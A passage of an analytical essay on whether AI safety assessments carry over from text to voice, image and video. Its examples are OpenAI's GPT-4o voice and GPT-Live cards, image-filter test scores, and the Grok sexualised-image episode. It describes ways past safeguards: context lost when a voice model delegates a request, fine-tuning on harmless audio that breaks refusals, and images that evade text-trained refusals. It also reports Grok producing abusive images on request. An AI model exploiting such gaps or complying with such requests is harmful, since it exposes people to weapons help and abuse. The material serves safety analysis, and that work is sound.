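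OpenAI checked that the results did not depend on a single artificial voice. It generated questions in voices based on 27 English speakers from many countries and compared the results with those for three of its own preset voices. The model did very slightly worse on general knowledge with the wider range of voices, but the difference was not significant, and its refusals did not change. In 2026, OpenAI built some of its tests for GPT-Live from recordings that users had agreed to share.

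### What the voice tests found

Impersonation was one of OpenAI's main concerns. Someone might play the model a clip of another person and have it speak in that person's voice to commit fraud or spread false information. The model also imitated people by accident. In a recording that OpenAI published with the card, it suddenly exclaims "No!" and then continues in a voice much like the tester's.

OpenAI trained the model to use only a few preset voices, made with actors. It also added a separate classifier that checks the audio as the model produces it and stops the output if the voice changes. In OpenAI's own tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the preset voice. Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so about one alarm in 25 was false in English and one in 20 in other languages. A false alarm only interrupts a conversation, so it seems reasonable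 to accept some in order to catch every departure. However, catching every departure in a company's own samples doesn't guarantee the same result in public use.

The model might also recognise people by their voices, which would threaten their privacy and could aid surveillance. OpenAI trained it to refuse to name a speaker from the sound alone, but to answer when the words themselves contain enough information. For example, it should name Abraham Lincoln if a stranger recites "four score and seven years ago", but refuse to identify a celebrity reading a random sentence. An early version refused 83% of the requests it should have refused, and the released version refused 98%. The share of permitted requests it handled correctly rose from 70% to 83%.

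The model did less well when asked to guess things about the speaker. OpenAI wanted it to refuse to judge how intelligent someone sounds and to answer cautiously when asked about an accent. The early version responded correctly 60% of the time, and the released version 84%.

OpenAI also restricted some content because it was in audio. It blocked requests for erotic and violent speech, which it thought might be more harmful than the same words in text. In the limited early release, it instructed the model not to sing at all, to avoid copyright problems. The refusals the model had learned in text worked about as well in speech.

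The results on voices and speakers are good evidence for separate tests because they concern behaviour that text tests cannot measure. The early version's scores also show how much would have gone wrong if OpenAI had relied on its text training. But these results all concern privacy, fraud and similar harms, and OpenAI treated the most severe risks differently.

### The severe risks OpenAI tested only in text

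OpenAI wrote in its summary of the card that its findings indicate the voice "doesn't meaningfully increase Preparedness risks". Its framework then tracked four categories of severe risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy and improve itself. Persuasion was the only one OpenAI tested in speech. It rated the other three Low based on tests in text.

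METR and Apollo Research, two outside evaluators, assessed GPT-4o's autonomy after its text launch, but OpenAI notes that these assessments concentrated on text and vision rather than voice.

The word "findings" is too broad, because OpenAI had a finding only about persuasion. It made an assumption about the other three categories, and the only reason it gave was a footnote saying that the choice of modality depended on the risk. The footnote also describes most of the severe-risk tests as covering text and vision, but the section on those tests mentions only text.

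OpenAI was more careful about medicine. It gave the model 22 written tests of clinical knowledge and reported good results, but said future work had to establish whether the results carried over to audio, a caveat that would also have suited the biology rating.

For a 2024 model, the assumption was reasonable in cybersecurity and autonomy. A model does these tests by writing commands and code, and the ability to hear and talk would not have made GPT-4o better at that. GPT-4o also did badly on the tests. It solved 1% of the professional-level hacking challenges when given ten attempts at each, and it never completed a full self-replication task in 100 trials.

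The need for a spoken test is harder to judge in biology. A voice was unlikely to make the model much more helpful in a laboratory, but a spoken test would have taken OpenAI little extra work and given the summary some evidence on biology. OpenAI already had written questions on laboratory troubleshooting and practical know-how, on which GPT-4o scored 69%, and software to turn written questions into speech. It even played the model general exam questions in virology and college biology to compare the different voices.

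OpenAI's best defence is that the test was unlikely to change its decision. Under its framework at the time, OpenAI could release any model rated Medium or below once safeguards were in place, and GPT-4o was already rated Medium overall because of persuasion. If the voice had raised the biology rating from Low to Medium, the overall rating would have stayed the same and the release would have gone ahead. Only a rise of two levels could have stopped it, and a voice alone seems unlikely to cause one.

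That defence does not apply to a model such as GPT-5.6, which OpenAI already rates High in biology. Whether such a model can be released depends on its safeguards, and a text test cannot show whether they still work when the user speaks.

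## The view that the existing assessment carries over, and GPT-Live

OpenAI relied on text results for GPT-4o's voice in three of its four severe-risk categories, and gave its reasons only in a footnote. There is a better argument for carrying over the existing assessment than the one in that footnote.

Developers already reuse results between text models. OpenAI relied on its original assessment of GPT-5 for GPT-5.1, and kept treating the newer model as High in biology. GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with extra computation running in parallel, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* treats the safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for Pro. OpenAI tested Pro separately where it thought the extra computation could materially change the risk. Someone who favours carry-over could reasonably ask why adding voice to a model needs stricter treatment than upgrading it.

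### The case for carrying results over

On this view, an assistant can help a would-be poisoner because of what it learned about pathogens in training, and that learning is the same whether it answers in text or speech. If its written protocol is wrong, its spoken one will be wrong too, and this is nearly certain in a chained system.

However, OpenAI's biology threshold is based on how much help a person gets, which depends on more than the model's knowledge. Hands-free speech probably adds little help, but the invented company's camera could add a lot, so the argument that the existing assessment carries over is stronger for voice than for a camera.

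A related premise is that speech gives the model a new channel but no new knowledge. This is true of a speech generator that reads out finished text. A native model also learns from recordings, though these seem unlikely to teach it much about weapons that it couldn't learn from text. The more serious objection is that refusals and filters may work less well in speech, so the safeguard tests need to be repeated even if the capability assessment can be reused.

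Voice models are also often weaker than the flagship the developer has already assessed, partly because they have to answer almost immediately. If the flagship can't do something dangerous, a weaker model presumably can't either. The EU Code's exception for similarly safe models rests on much the same reasoning, as does Google's reuse of results between text models.

But this comparison can show that the voice model is below the threshold only if the flagship is below it too. A voice model weaker than a flagship rated High in biology could still be High itself. "Weaker" also usually means lower scores on general tests, and a model can score lower overall while being just as good at one dangerous task.

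The last premise is practical. OpenAI divides its severe-risk tests into automated ones and "deep dives", which can include expert red teaming and laboratory studies by outside evaluators. Deep dives are slow and expensive. A virologist who spends a week confirming that a model's spoken answers contain no more knowledge than its written ones can't spend that week attacking its filters. This is a good reason not to repeat a laboratory study for every new voice, but it hardly justifies skipping the automated tests, which OpenAI could convert to speech with software it already had in 2024.

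A carried-over result also keeps any error in the original. OpenAI regards a single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. If testers underestimated the flagship's abilities, a developer who applies their result to a later voice model underestimates that model's abilities too.

### How GPT-Live passes work to a stronger model

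OpenAI made its fullest use of this argument for a voice product in July 2026, when it released GPT-Live-1 for paying users and GPT-Live-1 mini for everyone else. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the voice model decides many times a second whether to speak, wait, interrupt or call a tool. If a question needs a web search or longer reasoning, the voice model hands the task to a stronger model, which OpenAI calls delegation, and keeps the conversation going until it can report the result.

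At launch the stronger model was GPT-5.5, with the Instant version used for quick answers and the Thinking version for users who wanted more reasoning. The safeguards behind the voice were therefore partly documented elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), for example, has sections on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) and on hostile instructions hidden in other material.

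Suppose someone asks GPT-Live for help growing a pathogen. If the voice model delegates the question to GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5's safety training determines whether it refuses. If the voice model answers by itself, it can use only its own knowledge, which OpenAI believes is too limited to reach the High threshold. OpenAI can therefore argue that it has already dealt with the risk in both cases.

Delegation also let OpenAI add voice without retraining GPT-5.5, so the text results still describe the model that answers the hard questions. A developer can't be as sure that text results still apply with a single native network such as GPT-4o.

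### The ruling on severe risks

OpenAI's GPT-Live card reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the launch and decided that neither voice model, "when operating without delegation", could plausibly be High in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. The word "plausibly" comes from the framework's trigger for new tests, so the decision seems to excuse the voice models, taken alone, from the full set of automated tests.

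OpenAI supports the ruling differently in each category. It did not run the self-improvement tests because the voice models were less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking "across several intelligence evaluations". This is the most convincing case for carry-over. Even GPT-5.6, the new flagship OpenAI released a day after publishing the GPT-Live card, was below High in self-improvement. A voice model weaker than the previous flagship is therefore very unlikely to reach High.

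In cybersecurity, the flagship's safeguards apply to any work it receives. On their own, the voice models can't run code and lack broad access to tools, so OpenAI considered their cyber risk "highly constrained at launch". That judgment describes the product more than the model. OpenAI aims to test models with the best available tools, and it could add tools later without changing the model. It evidently saw this problem, because it promised to reassess its cyber safeguards before enabling more tools.

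The comparison with GPT-5.5 would not have helped much in biology. OpenAI had treated its flagships as High in that area since GPT-5, so a model weaker than one of them could still be High. OpenAI relied instead on the flagship's safeguards, on automated monitors that can interrupt or end a call, and on action against the accounts of people who misuse the service. The card contains no biology results for the voice models.

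The ruling concerns the voice models without delegation, but OpenAI ran the card's evaluations with delegation, because that is how people use the product. In the launch post, GPT-Live-1 did much better than OpenAI's previous voice model on GPQA, a test of expert-level science, but again with GPT-5.5 available in the background. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the published results how well the voice model answers biology questions by itself. The ruling is probably right, since OpenAI designed the model to delegate difficult questions, but outsiders have to take it on trust.

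The ruling also matters less than it first appears, because ChatGPT users never get the voice model alone. They get it paired with the flagship, and the pair can draw on all of the flagship's knowledge. Safety in biology therefore depends mainly on whether the flagship's safeguards work in spoken conversations.

### A weaker model that affects people differently

The view that the existing assessment carries over is least convincing when the new channel changes how a model affects people. GPT-Live may be worse at reasoning than GPT-5.5, but OpenAI designed it to be pleasant to talk to. OpenAI reports in its launch post that people strongly preferred it to the previous voice mode in matched conversations of five to ten minutes. A reasoning test can't predict how readily people will believe such a voice or how attached they will become to it.

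People can also use it for many hours a day. The Hungarian edition of OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT kiadási megjegyzések*, lists daily limits of three hours on the Plus plan and 15 hours on the cheaper Pro plan, with no limit on the more expensive Pro plan.

OpenAI wrote new voice tests for these effects rather than relying on the existing assessment. The tests covered emotional reliance and several other everyday harms, and OpenAI planned to keep measuring reliance after launch. Its severe-risk ruling could leave out persuasion only because its Preparedness Framework no longer covers it. Google's framework has a threshold for manipulation, so a developer following it could not rule out severe risk by showing that its voice model was less intelligent than its flagship model.

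### Strong answers through a different channel

Delegation creates a different problem, because requests and answers pass through more steps between the caller and the flagship, and context can be lost along the way. Suppose a caller spends ten minutes making threats against a neighbour and then asks an innocent-sounding question about toxins. The flagship might refuse to answer if its input included the threats, but it would have no grounds for refusing if the voice model passed on only the question.

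The answer can also change on the way back. In a code sample for developers, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) shows an application sending the conversation's context to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asking for a reply in two short spoken sentences. Short replies are good practice for a phone call, but the sample also shows that the developer's application decides what context the stronger model receives and what form its answer takes. Shortening the answer might remove a warning.

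The checks are also timed differently. In a text product, a filter can examine a complete answer before the user reads any of it. GPT-Live's monitors check speech as the conversation unfolds, so a caller may already have heard part of an answer before the system cuts it off.

In OpenAI's favour, these monitors are an extra layer of protection. A harmful answer from the flagship has to get past the flagship's own safeguards and then the voice monitors. If the voice model passes on the full context, the combined system could well be safer than text alone. OpenAI could test this by playing known biology jailbreaks to the finished product and counting the harmful spoken answers. The card reports that GPT-Live did far better than its predecessor on spoken tests of illicit requests in general, but it gives no separate result for biology. OpenAI's description of the red teaming names areas such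 as impersonation, self-harm and scams, but not biology.

### A native model that also changes in text

If a company adds a modality by training its existing model further, the old text results come from a network that has since changed. The invented company might unintentionally weaken some of the refusals its assistant learned in text while teaching it to understand speech. The assistant might also get better at something dangerous, though that seems less likely if the new training is mostly ordinary conversation.

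An ordinary update can have this kind of side effect. The thinking version of GPT-5.1 was worse than its predecessor at handling self-harm requests that included images, although the GPT-5.1 models did about as well as their predecessors on image tests overall. OpenAI noticed because it had run the image tests again. It carried over the severe-risk assessment for the same release, which was reasonable for biology because it was already treating the model as High. A model just below High would have needed more care, since a small gain could have moved it into that category.

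For a retrained native model, the obvious precaution is to repeat the automated text tests and test the new modality. The text tests already exist and take little expert time to run. If the scores haven't changed, the company has a much better reason to reuse its laboratory studies.

### What has changed since July

OpenAI has since extended GPT-Live well beyond the product the card described. On July 23, two weeks after the card, it began offering business and education customers a voice feature that can control a user's computer and coordinate several AI agents, according to the Bengali edition of its release notes, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise ও Edu*. A spoken request could now lead to actions on someone's computer, so cyber risk is worth reassessing even if OpenAI's promise to reassess did not apply. OpenAI could argue that it did not, because the agents have the tools and the voice model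 only delegates to them, and that is a fair reading of the card.

On September 10, OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to outside developers, who could connect it to phone lines and choose the model behind it. One option was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had just rated Critical in cybersecurity. Astra has its own safeguards, so the July argument still applies, but a failure in the voice channel could now expose a more dangerous model.

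Developers could also choose a model from another company, and in that case the argument about inherited safeguards no longer works. That model has only the safeguards its maker gave it, and OpenAI can't vouch for those. OpenAI might reply that anyone with a dangerous text model already has the dangerous answers. This is quite persuasive for biology, but much less so for a fraudster who has plenty of text and lacks a convincing voice. OpenAI did not mention a new risk assessment in the announcement.

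OpenAI released GPT-Live-1.1 and a smaller version, Quip, on October 15, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists a separate system card for GPT-Live-1.1, but a card alone doesn't establish that OpenAI ran any new severe-risk tests, as the July card shows.

On November 2, OpenAI let all organisations using the developer version make outgoing phone calls with GPT-Live. Later that month it opened GPT-Live-1.1 to developers, who could again choose the back-end model (凤凰网, *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放*, 2026).

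According to OpenAI's *Release notes*, voice use has nearly doubled since July and almost all voice users are now on GPT-Live, but live video and screen sharing still run on the older Advanced Voice. When OpenAI moves live video to GPT-Live, it will need a better argument than the one it used for speech, as the invented company needs one for its camera.

### What outsiders would need to check the claim

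For major deployments, OpenAI has committed to publishing the scope of its tests, its capability evaluations in each tracked category and the reasons for its decision. The GPT-Live card gives reasons but only some of the evidence for them.

| What a developer should publish | What OpenAI published for GPT-Live in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| The assessed model, and whether the new one is the same network, a retrained version or a separate model | GPT-5.5 Thinking as the comparison for self-improvement, but not what the voice models were built from |
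| Scores for both models on the same tests, with delegation switched off | A statement that the voice models scored lower on several unnamed tests |
| Results of attacks through the new modality in each severe-risk category | Spoken tests of illicit requests in general, with no separate biology or cyber result |
| The back-end models and tools that the decision covers | GPT-5.5 at launch, with later flagships to replace it, and no code execution by the voice models |
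| The changes that would require a new assessment, and the outcome of each one | A promise to reassess cyber safeguards before adding tools |

Most of this would reveal little to attackers. A developer can publish a score without the questions, and OpenAI's framework already allows it to redact sensitive details. A short dated note after each reassessment would be especially useful, even if the developer decided to change nothing. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reassessed the cyber risk before it let people control their computers by voice, or decided that its promise didn't apply.

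## The view that harms from generated media belong to product policy

OpenAI tested GPT-Live for emotional reliance and other everyday harms, but kept those tests separate from its ruling on severe risks. Some people think most harms from generated voices, pictures and video should be handled this way. A faked video of a politician or a sexual image of a classmate can do great harm, but on this view the developer should prevent such harm through product policy and keep the safety framework for weapons, cyberattacks and similar dangers.

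### The case for keeping the two apart

The first argument for this view is that the worst risks should get attention in proportion to their size. OpenAI limited its framework to mass casualties and vast economic losses for this reason, and it relies on its other safety work for lesser harms. Google DeepMind gives a similar reason for concentrating its framework on the most critical threats. Few people can judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and their time is better spent on that than on faked photographs of celebrities.

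Generated media also does a different kind of harm. Suppose the invented company lets its assistant edit photographs. The skill that removes a stranger from a holiday picture can also remove someone's clothes. A capability assessment would find this skill in any good image editor, so it wouldn't help the company decide which edits to allow. Whether an edit does harm depends largely on who is in the picture and whether they agreed to it. Unlike a threshold of dangerous ability, content rules can take this into account.

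Mistakes in product policy are also easier to correct. If a filter misses some kind of fake, the company can tighten it within days, but it can't take back instructions its model has given for growing a pathogen. GPT-4o fits this view well, because OpenAI didn't need a framework category for cloned voices to handle voice imitation.

The law can also address some of these harms. Under the EU's AI Act, developers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. Systems already on the market in August 2026 had until December 2 to comply, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*. Such a mark could help someone who would otherwise believe a faked speech, but it does much less for a woman in a sexualised picture, because she suffers even if everyone knows the picture is fake.

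### Why OpenAI took persuasion out of its framework

Persuasion is a harder case for this view, because OpenAI used to treat it as a severe risk and test for it. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead address it through its Model Spec (its published rules for how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

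OpenAI gave two reasons in the framework itself. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as shared standards for recording where a picture came from and state laws on AI-generated content. It also said that persuasion did not fit the five criteria for a tracked category, but did not specify which criteria it failed to meet.

The best reason for excluding persuasion may be the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, since opinions usually change slowly and can change back. Severity is the next best, because nobody can easily attribute thousands of deaths to an influence campaign. Newness is debatable, because governments ran propaganda campaigns long before 2021, but the criterion also takes account of scale and cost, and a chatbot can argue with millions of people cheaply. Measurability is unlikely to have been the reason, since OpenAI had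 already measured persuasion in GPT-4o.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) concluded that this last requirement was the only technical ground for the change. He accepts its purpose, because a developer has less need to prevent a harm that people can deal with once it starts. But he objects that people may not want to undo a harm if the model has persuaded them that nothing is wrong. OpenAI's old framework defined Critical persuasion as the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. A label on a video or a state election law would be little protection against a model with that ability.

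Mowshowitz also criticised OpenAI for leaving persuasion out of its new Research Categories, a list of abilities that need more study before OpenAI can track them fully. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to that list from its main one. He worried that a company that stops tracking a risk while it is mild will notice too late that it has become serious.

Other critics spoke to Fortune for *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, said the decision ignored context, because persuasion can be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights manipulated media, called the decision a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought it would be troubling if companies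 dropped risks from their frameworks just as their systems approached them.

One safety researcher outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously, defended the change to Goldman and Kahn. He said that terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with disinformation, and that persuasion was vaguer than a weapons attack and difficult to test before release. Testing is a serious problem because a trial in which people talk to a model for a few minutes provides little evidence about a campaign that runs for months through thousands of accounts.

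Still, this is a better argument for adding monitoring after release than for dropping the tests. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o's voice showed that such a test can reveal that testers' expectations are wrong.

### The GPT-4o image launch

OpenAI had put this view into practice before it rewrote the framework. When it added image generation to GPT-4o on March 25, 2025, it stated in a footnote to its addendum that the launch "did not trigger additional Preparedness evaluations" beyond the original ones for GPT-4o. The addendum reports tests for forbidden content, the recognition of children in photographs, and bias, but no new test in any framework category.

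Persuasion was still a tracked category that day and remained one for three more weeks. OpenAI had tested GPT-4o's persuasiveness in text and speech. The addendum lists photorealism as a source of new risk but includes no such test for pictures. OpenAI may have believed that pictures could not change the rating, but the addendum gives no reason for the omission.

OpenAI also warned that, without safety controls, the model could provide schematics and instructions for making weapons. It treated this risk as a matter for its content rules and tested whether the system blocked requests for images that would help with weapons, violence or other crimes, using 25 examples from human testers and 309 automatically generated ones. The system avoided forbidden output about 99.9% of the time on the human examples and 97.7% on the automated ones. These tests measure how well the safeguards work, so they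 can't show whether a drawing that got through would help a beginner. OpenAI did not test this for biology until a later image model.

Testing for everyday harms was more thorough. Outside testers tried to make the system produce prohibited images, and OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into automated tests. With only the filters on prompts and images, 95.5% of outcomes complied with OpenAI's rules. When the chat model could also refuse, compliance rose to 97.1%, but the share of acceptable requests that the system carried out fell from 94.1% to 85.6%. A company can reasonably accept a few more bad images in order to refuse less satire and art. The same choice would be much harder to defend for help with a pathogen, which is another reason to handle the two kinds of harm separately.

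At launch, OpenAI did not let users edit uploaded images of photorealistic children. To enforce this, it adapted a classifier it had built for Sora, its video generator. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier recognised 97% of the photorealistic children. About a fifth of the images it labelled as photorealistic children were mislabelled, partly because OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children.

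OpenAI tried to stop its earlier DALL·E models from depicting any public figure, but it let GPT-4o depict adult public figures unless they opted out. It wanted to allow satire and educational uses, and planned to adjust the rule after watching how people used the model. The change shows that product policy is flexible, but also that a company can loosen its rules while its images are becoming more realistic.

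### What the content-filter scores measure

In April 2026, OpenAI reported that 99.1% of its attempts to produce forbidden pictures with ChatGPT Images 2.0 ended safely. Its staff had written prompts meant to break the rules, and the model made 3,112 images from them. An automated grader judged each image ten times and found by consensus that 685 violated policy. OpenAI's checks on prompts and images caught 658 of these and missed 27.

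Most of the 99.1% therefore consists of acceptable images that the filters didn't need to block. Of the images that broke the rules, the filters missed 3.9%. In thinking mode, where the model reasons and can search the web before drawing, they missed 58 of 464, or 12.5%. Yet the overall score in that mode was slightly better, at 99.2%, because the model produced far fewer forbidden images. The two overall scores alone don't show that the filters caught a smaller share of forbidden images in thinking mode.

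The table gives the share of attempts that ended with a forbidden image getting past all the safeguards.

| System | Test | Forbidden images that got through |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o image generation, March 2025 | Outside testers' conversations | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o image generation, March 2025 | Prompts based on real-world scenarios | 6.8% |
| Images 2.0, standard mode, April 2026 | 3,112 images from adversarial prompts | 0.9% |
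| Images 2.0, thinking mode, April 2026 | 6,944 images from the same prompts, repeated | 0.8% |
| Images 2.0, tested again in September 2026 | Adversarial prompts for the Images 2.5 card | 1.64% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst, September 2026 | Same as the row above | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare, September 2026 | Same as the row above | 1.41% |

The tests differ too much for the table to show a reliable trend. Images 2.0 itself scored about 0.9% in April and 1.64% in September. In the September comparison, OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the old and new models in how many forbidden images got through.

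In the September results, when prompts sought sexual content, Sunburst, one of the two Images 2.5 models, produced a harmless picture only 10.4% of the time. OpenAI's checks blocked 89.1%, and 0.52% got through. Protection against sexual images thus depends almost entirely on blocking, so a company that ran a similar model with weak checks could immediately have a serious problem.

Even a very good score is weak evidence of how much harm a product does. If Sunburst's users sent a million prompts like those in the September test, they would see about 11,000 forbidden pictures. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many such prompts it receives, and the company warns that its test prompts don't reflect ordinary use. The overall score also gives a mildly gory picture the same weight as a sexual image of a child.

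The score also depends on the company's own rules. If a developer permits sexual images of real adults, its filter can let them all through and still score 100%. There is also abuse that no filter can detect. OpenAI noted in the GPT-4o addendum that a picture may be recognisable as bullying only to the person it targets.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

The largest test of product policy so far involved Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and built into his social network, X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photograph of a real person and describe in a few words how to change it. Many asked it to undress people, including children. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that the tool generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which then spread on X. She takes the figure from the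 Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

The research group AI Forensics examined how people used the tool, drawing on 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok in the week from December 25. Over half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women (reported by Computer Weekly). That category includes legal images, so the figures don't show how many victims there were.

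Governments reacted quickly. Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* (2026) reported that Malaysia had restricted Grok nationwide by January 12. The British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation the same day. According to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*, X limited its Grok account's image tools to paying subscribers and announced that it would block such images in countries where they are illegal. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI-generated images were still on the Grok platform.

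Eleven months after the scandal, neither Ofcom nor the European Commission had reached a final decision. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open on October 14. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom narrowed the investigation that day to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting. The Commission had not decided its case either when Vergnolle wrote in December.

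The investigations bear directly on reassessment because one of Ofcom's original questions was whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). British law therefore requires reassessment before significant changes, which could include adding an image tool. This duty applies to X because X is a social network. Many chatbots fall partly or entirely outside the law, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, so a company that offered the same tool in a separate app might have no such duty.

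In the EU, very large platforms must assess the risks of their services every year. X had published three of these assessments, and Vergnolle found that none mentioned Grok as a possible risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" with adequate controls. She argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X's service or a closely related system.

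### Would a safety framework have caught it?

OpenAI's and Google's risk frameworks would almost certainly not have caught the problem with xAI's image tool. Tests under OpenAI's three tracked categories would have covered help with weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, and the tool could have passed them all and still undressed a child in an image on request. Google's threshold for manipulation would not have helped either, because it concerns people whose beliefs change while they talk to a model.

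The images meet most of OpenAI's five criteria, though. The path to harm is obvious, and filter tests can measure the risk. People could fake a nude photograph in 2021, but not this easily or on this scale. The harm is also immediate, and nobody can reliably recall a picture after others have copied it. Only severity clearly keeps the episode out of the framework, unless "grave injury" includes lasting psychological harm, which OpenAI's choice of tracked categories suggests it does not.

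On one reading, the episode supports the view that such harms belong to product policy. OpenAI had foreseen harmful edits of people's photographs in March 2025 and dealt with them through content rules and filters, including a ban on editing photographs of children. xAI failed to do the same ordinary work for Grok, and a biology test would not have fixed that. Vergnolle cites reports that xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, and a lawsuit that accuses the company of omitting standard guardrails.

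The episode can also be read as evidence against leaving these harms to product policy. If a model reaches a framework's threshold, the company has promised not to release it without adequate safeguards. Product policy often includes no such promise, so a company can add an image tool and write the rules after complaints arrive. Regulators can be slow to intervene. Griffiths (2026), who directs Ofcom's online safety work, acknowledged in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, that the court process for restricting a service's business is not especially speedy, and suggested a new power to order interim action in urgent cases.

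Both readings are partly right. Sexual images don't need a place beside biological weapons in a safety framework, but companies do need to test for them before release, and the Grok case suggests that some won't unless they have to. The EU has moved in this direction. It used to treat such images mainly as a matter of content, privacy and transparency (Euronews, 2026). Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has also banned companies from putting a system on the EU market without reasonable measures to prevent it from making them (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

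The invented company therefore needs working safeguards in its photo editor before launching it in the EU, whatever its safety framework covers. The ban may take time to enforce. A day after it began, nine of the ten most popular sites for undressing people in photographs were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

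## Whether refusals learned in text hold in speech, images and video

The invented company taught its assistant to refuse dangerous biology requests by training it on typed ones. Relying on that training for the new feature is reasonable if the assistant refuses just as reliably when the same request is spoken or comes with a picture. In tests published since 2024, refusals of plainly worded requests have mostly held up in speech but have often weakened when the request included an image.

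### Why refusals might transfer

In a chained system, the language model treats a spoken request like a typed one because it receives only text. A native model may also treat them alike if it represents speech, pictures and words in similar ways internally. The design of many models that read images encourages this. One network turns the picture into numbers, and a small connecting part converts those numbers into the form the language model uses for words. A photograph of a grenade might then affect the model much as the word "grenade" does.

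D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, looked for this overlap in three small open models. They compared each model's internal activity when it refused harmful text with its activity when it answered harmless text. The difference gave them a "refusal direction", a pattern of activity associated with refusing. They then amplified this pattern while asking the models to caption harmful and harmless pictures. At most layers of the networks, the models refused more of the harmful pictures than the harmless ones, even though the pattern came from text alone.

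However, the match was rough. Almost any picture pushed the models' activity towards refusal. When the researchers amplified the pattern at one layer of Google's Gemma 3, the model refused 96.4% of the harmless pictures. They had to correct for this push towards refusal before the method became useful.

In *MMAligner*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four open models harmless requests with images and pushed the models' activity along the refusal direction learned from text. The models then refused 68% to 92% of these requests, compared with at most 18% after a push of the same size in an unrelated direction. The models can therefore still refuse when an image is present, but harmful requests with images often fail to trigger a refusal. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, about 92% of harmful text requests produced enough activity along the refusal direction to cause a refusal, compared with 43%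 of the versions with images.

This means a developer that wants to repair the refusals may not have to teach them from scratch. But it doesn't support releasing a camera feature on the assumption that they already work.

### Why they might fail

Training a model on a new modality can weaken the refusals it already has. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, trained three open speech models further on harmless recordings. The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 8% of the spoken requests in a standard test before this training, and to 87% in the worst case after it. They could still recognise harmful content but had stopped refusing it.

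The worst case came from recordings the researchers had selected to expose the weakness. Randomly chosen recordings usually did less damage, and occasionally none. The experiments also left out examples of good refusals, which a company adding speech would normally include in the training, so the 87% result does not predict how a commercial release would behave. Still, the result is a good reason to repeat the safeguard tests after any such training, even if all the new data is harmless.

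Developers also have much less safety data for speech, images and video than for text. D'Incà and colleagues note that harmful images and video are harder to collect than harmful text, so models that accept images usually rely on refusals the language model learned earlier. In *Omni-SafetyBench*, Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested whether safety training on text alone also reduces harmful answers to requests with images or speech in MiniCPM-o 2.6, a small open model. After the training, harmful answers to text requests fell from 15.6% to 5.7%. For the same requests with an image, they fell from 62.3% to 40.5%, and with speech from 49.8% to 26.8%.

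Text training therefore helped in every modality but left large gaps. Training on safety examples that combined images and text reduced harmful answers to 13.6% for images and 16.9% for speech, even though the training included no speech. Developers may not need separate safety data for every modality, but text alone does not seem to be enough.

Filters that check requests and answers can have the same weakness. For GPT-4o, OpenAI ran its existing text filter on transcripts of what the user and the model said. This is a sensible way to catch a spoken request for a weapon, but a transcript doesn't record whether the speaker sounds like a child.

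Image editors can also refuse far less often when the harm is in the picture instead of the instruction. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, paired 660 images, half of them harmful, with nine editing instructions each. The image editors tested from Google and OpenAI refused 87.1% and 81.6% of harmful instructions, respectively. When only the picture was harmful and the instruction was neutral, such as a request to adjust the brightness, they refused 24.2% and 22.4%.

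Not all of the low figures are failures. A newspaper may have a good reason to brighten a photograph of a war, and Yang and colleagues accept that the right response is debatable. Both image editors reacted more strongly to sexual pictures than to other harmful ones, probably because detectors for nudity are well developed. Filters can evidently take account of a picture when developers build them to.

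### OpenAI's own tests of speech

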